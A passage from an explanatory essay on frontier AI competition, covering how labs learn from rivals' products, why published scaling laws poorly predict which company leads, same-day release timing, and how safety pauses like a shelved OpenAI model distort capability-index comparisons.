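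Copying between companies fits the dates better, if copying includes learning from a rival's finished product that a method works. Rivals could not learn from using GPT-4 until its release in March 2023, and a large pretraining run takes many months to prepare and complete. Reasoning training cost less to start, and the delays in the first table became shorter at about the time it arrived.

The published laws explain why so many companies thought large training runs were worth trying, but they are poor at explaining the order in which companies reached a given level of capability. All of them had the same papers, yet by early 2025 Meta was well behind DeepSeek. Staff moves and leaks may account for some of what the laws don't explain, though an index doesn't measure either.

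### When companies choose to release

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which are 0.3 points apart on the ECI. The two companies had also released models on the same day in August 2025. Given how often both were releasing models by then, the probability of two such days in ten months by chance is at most about one in ten. This suggests that at least one of them watches the other when choosing a release date, rather than following only its training schedule, but the evidence is weak, especially since nobody predicted the pattern beforehand.

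A company can time a release to match a rival's only if it has a model ready. Release dates are therefore an imperfect guide to when a developer reached a level of ability, and they can make rivals look more synchronized than their training runs were. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes the industry in late 2026 as releasing models every two to six weeks while developers hold back stronger ones for internal research. It also reports rumours of a GPT-6.2 model built on a large new base, based on leaks and traces in OpenAI's coding product.

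Safety decisions further weakened the link between compute spending and model releases in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release, over safety concerns. It had already paid for the model's compute, but an index of released models leaves out that spending. A rival who estimated OpenAI's budget correctly and applied the right scaling curve would still have got the release date wrong.

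A short pause can change the order of the leading developers. Between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the best ECI score rose by about 16 points a year. At that pace, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in September 2026 equaled six to seven weeks of progress.
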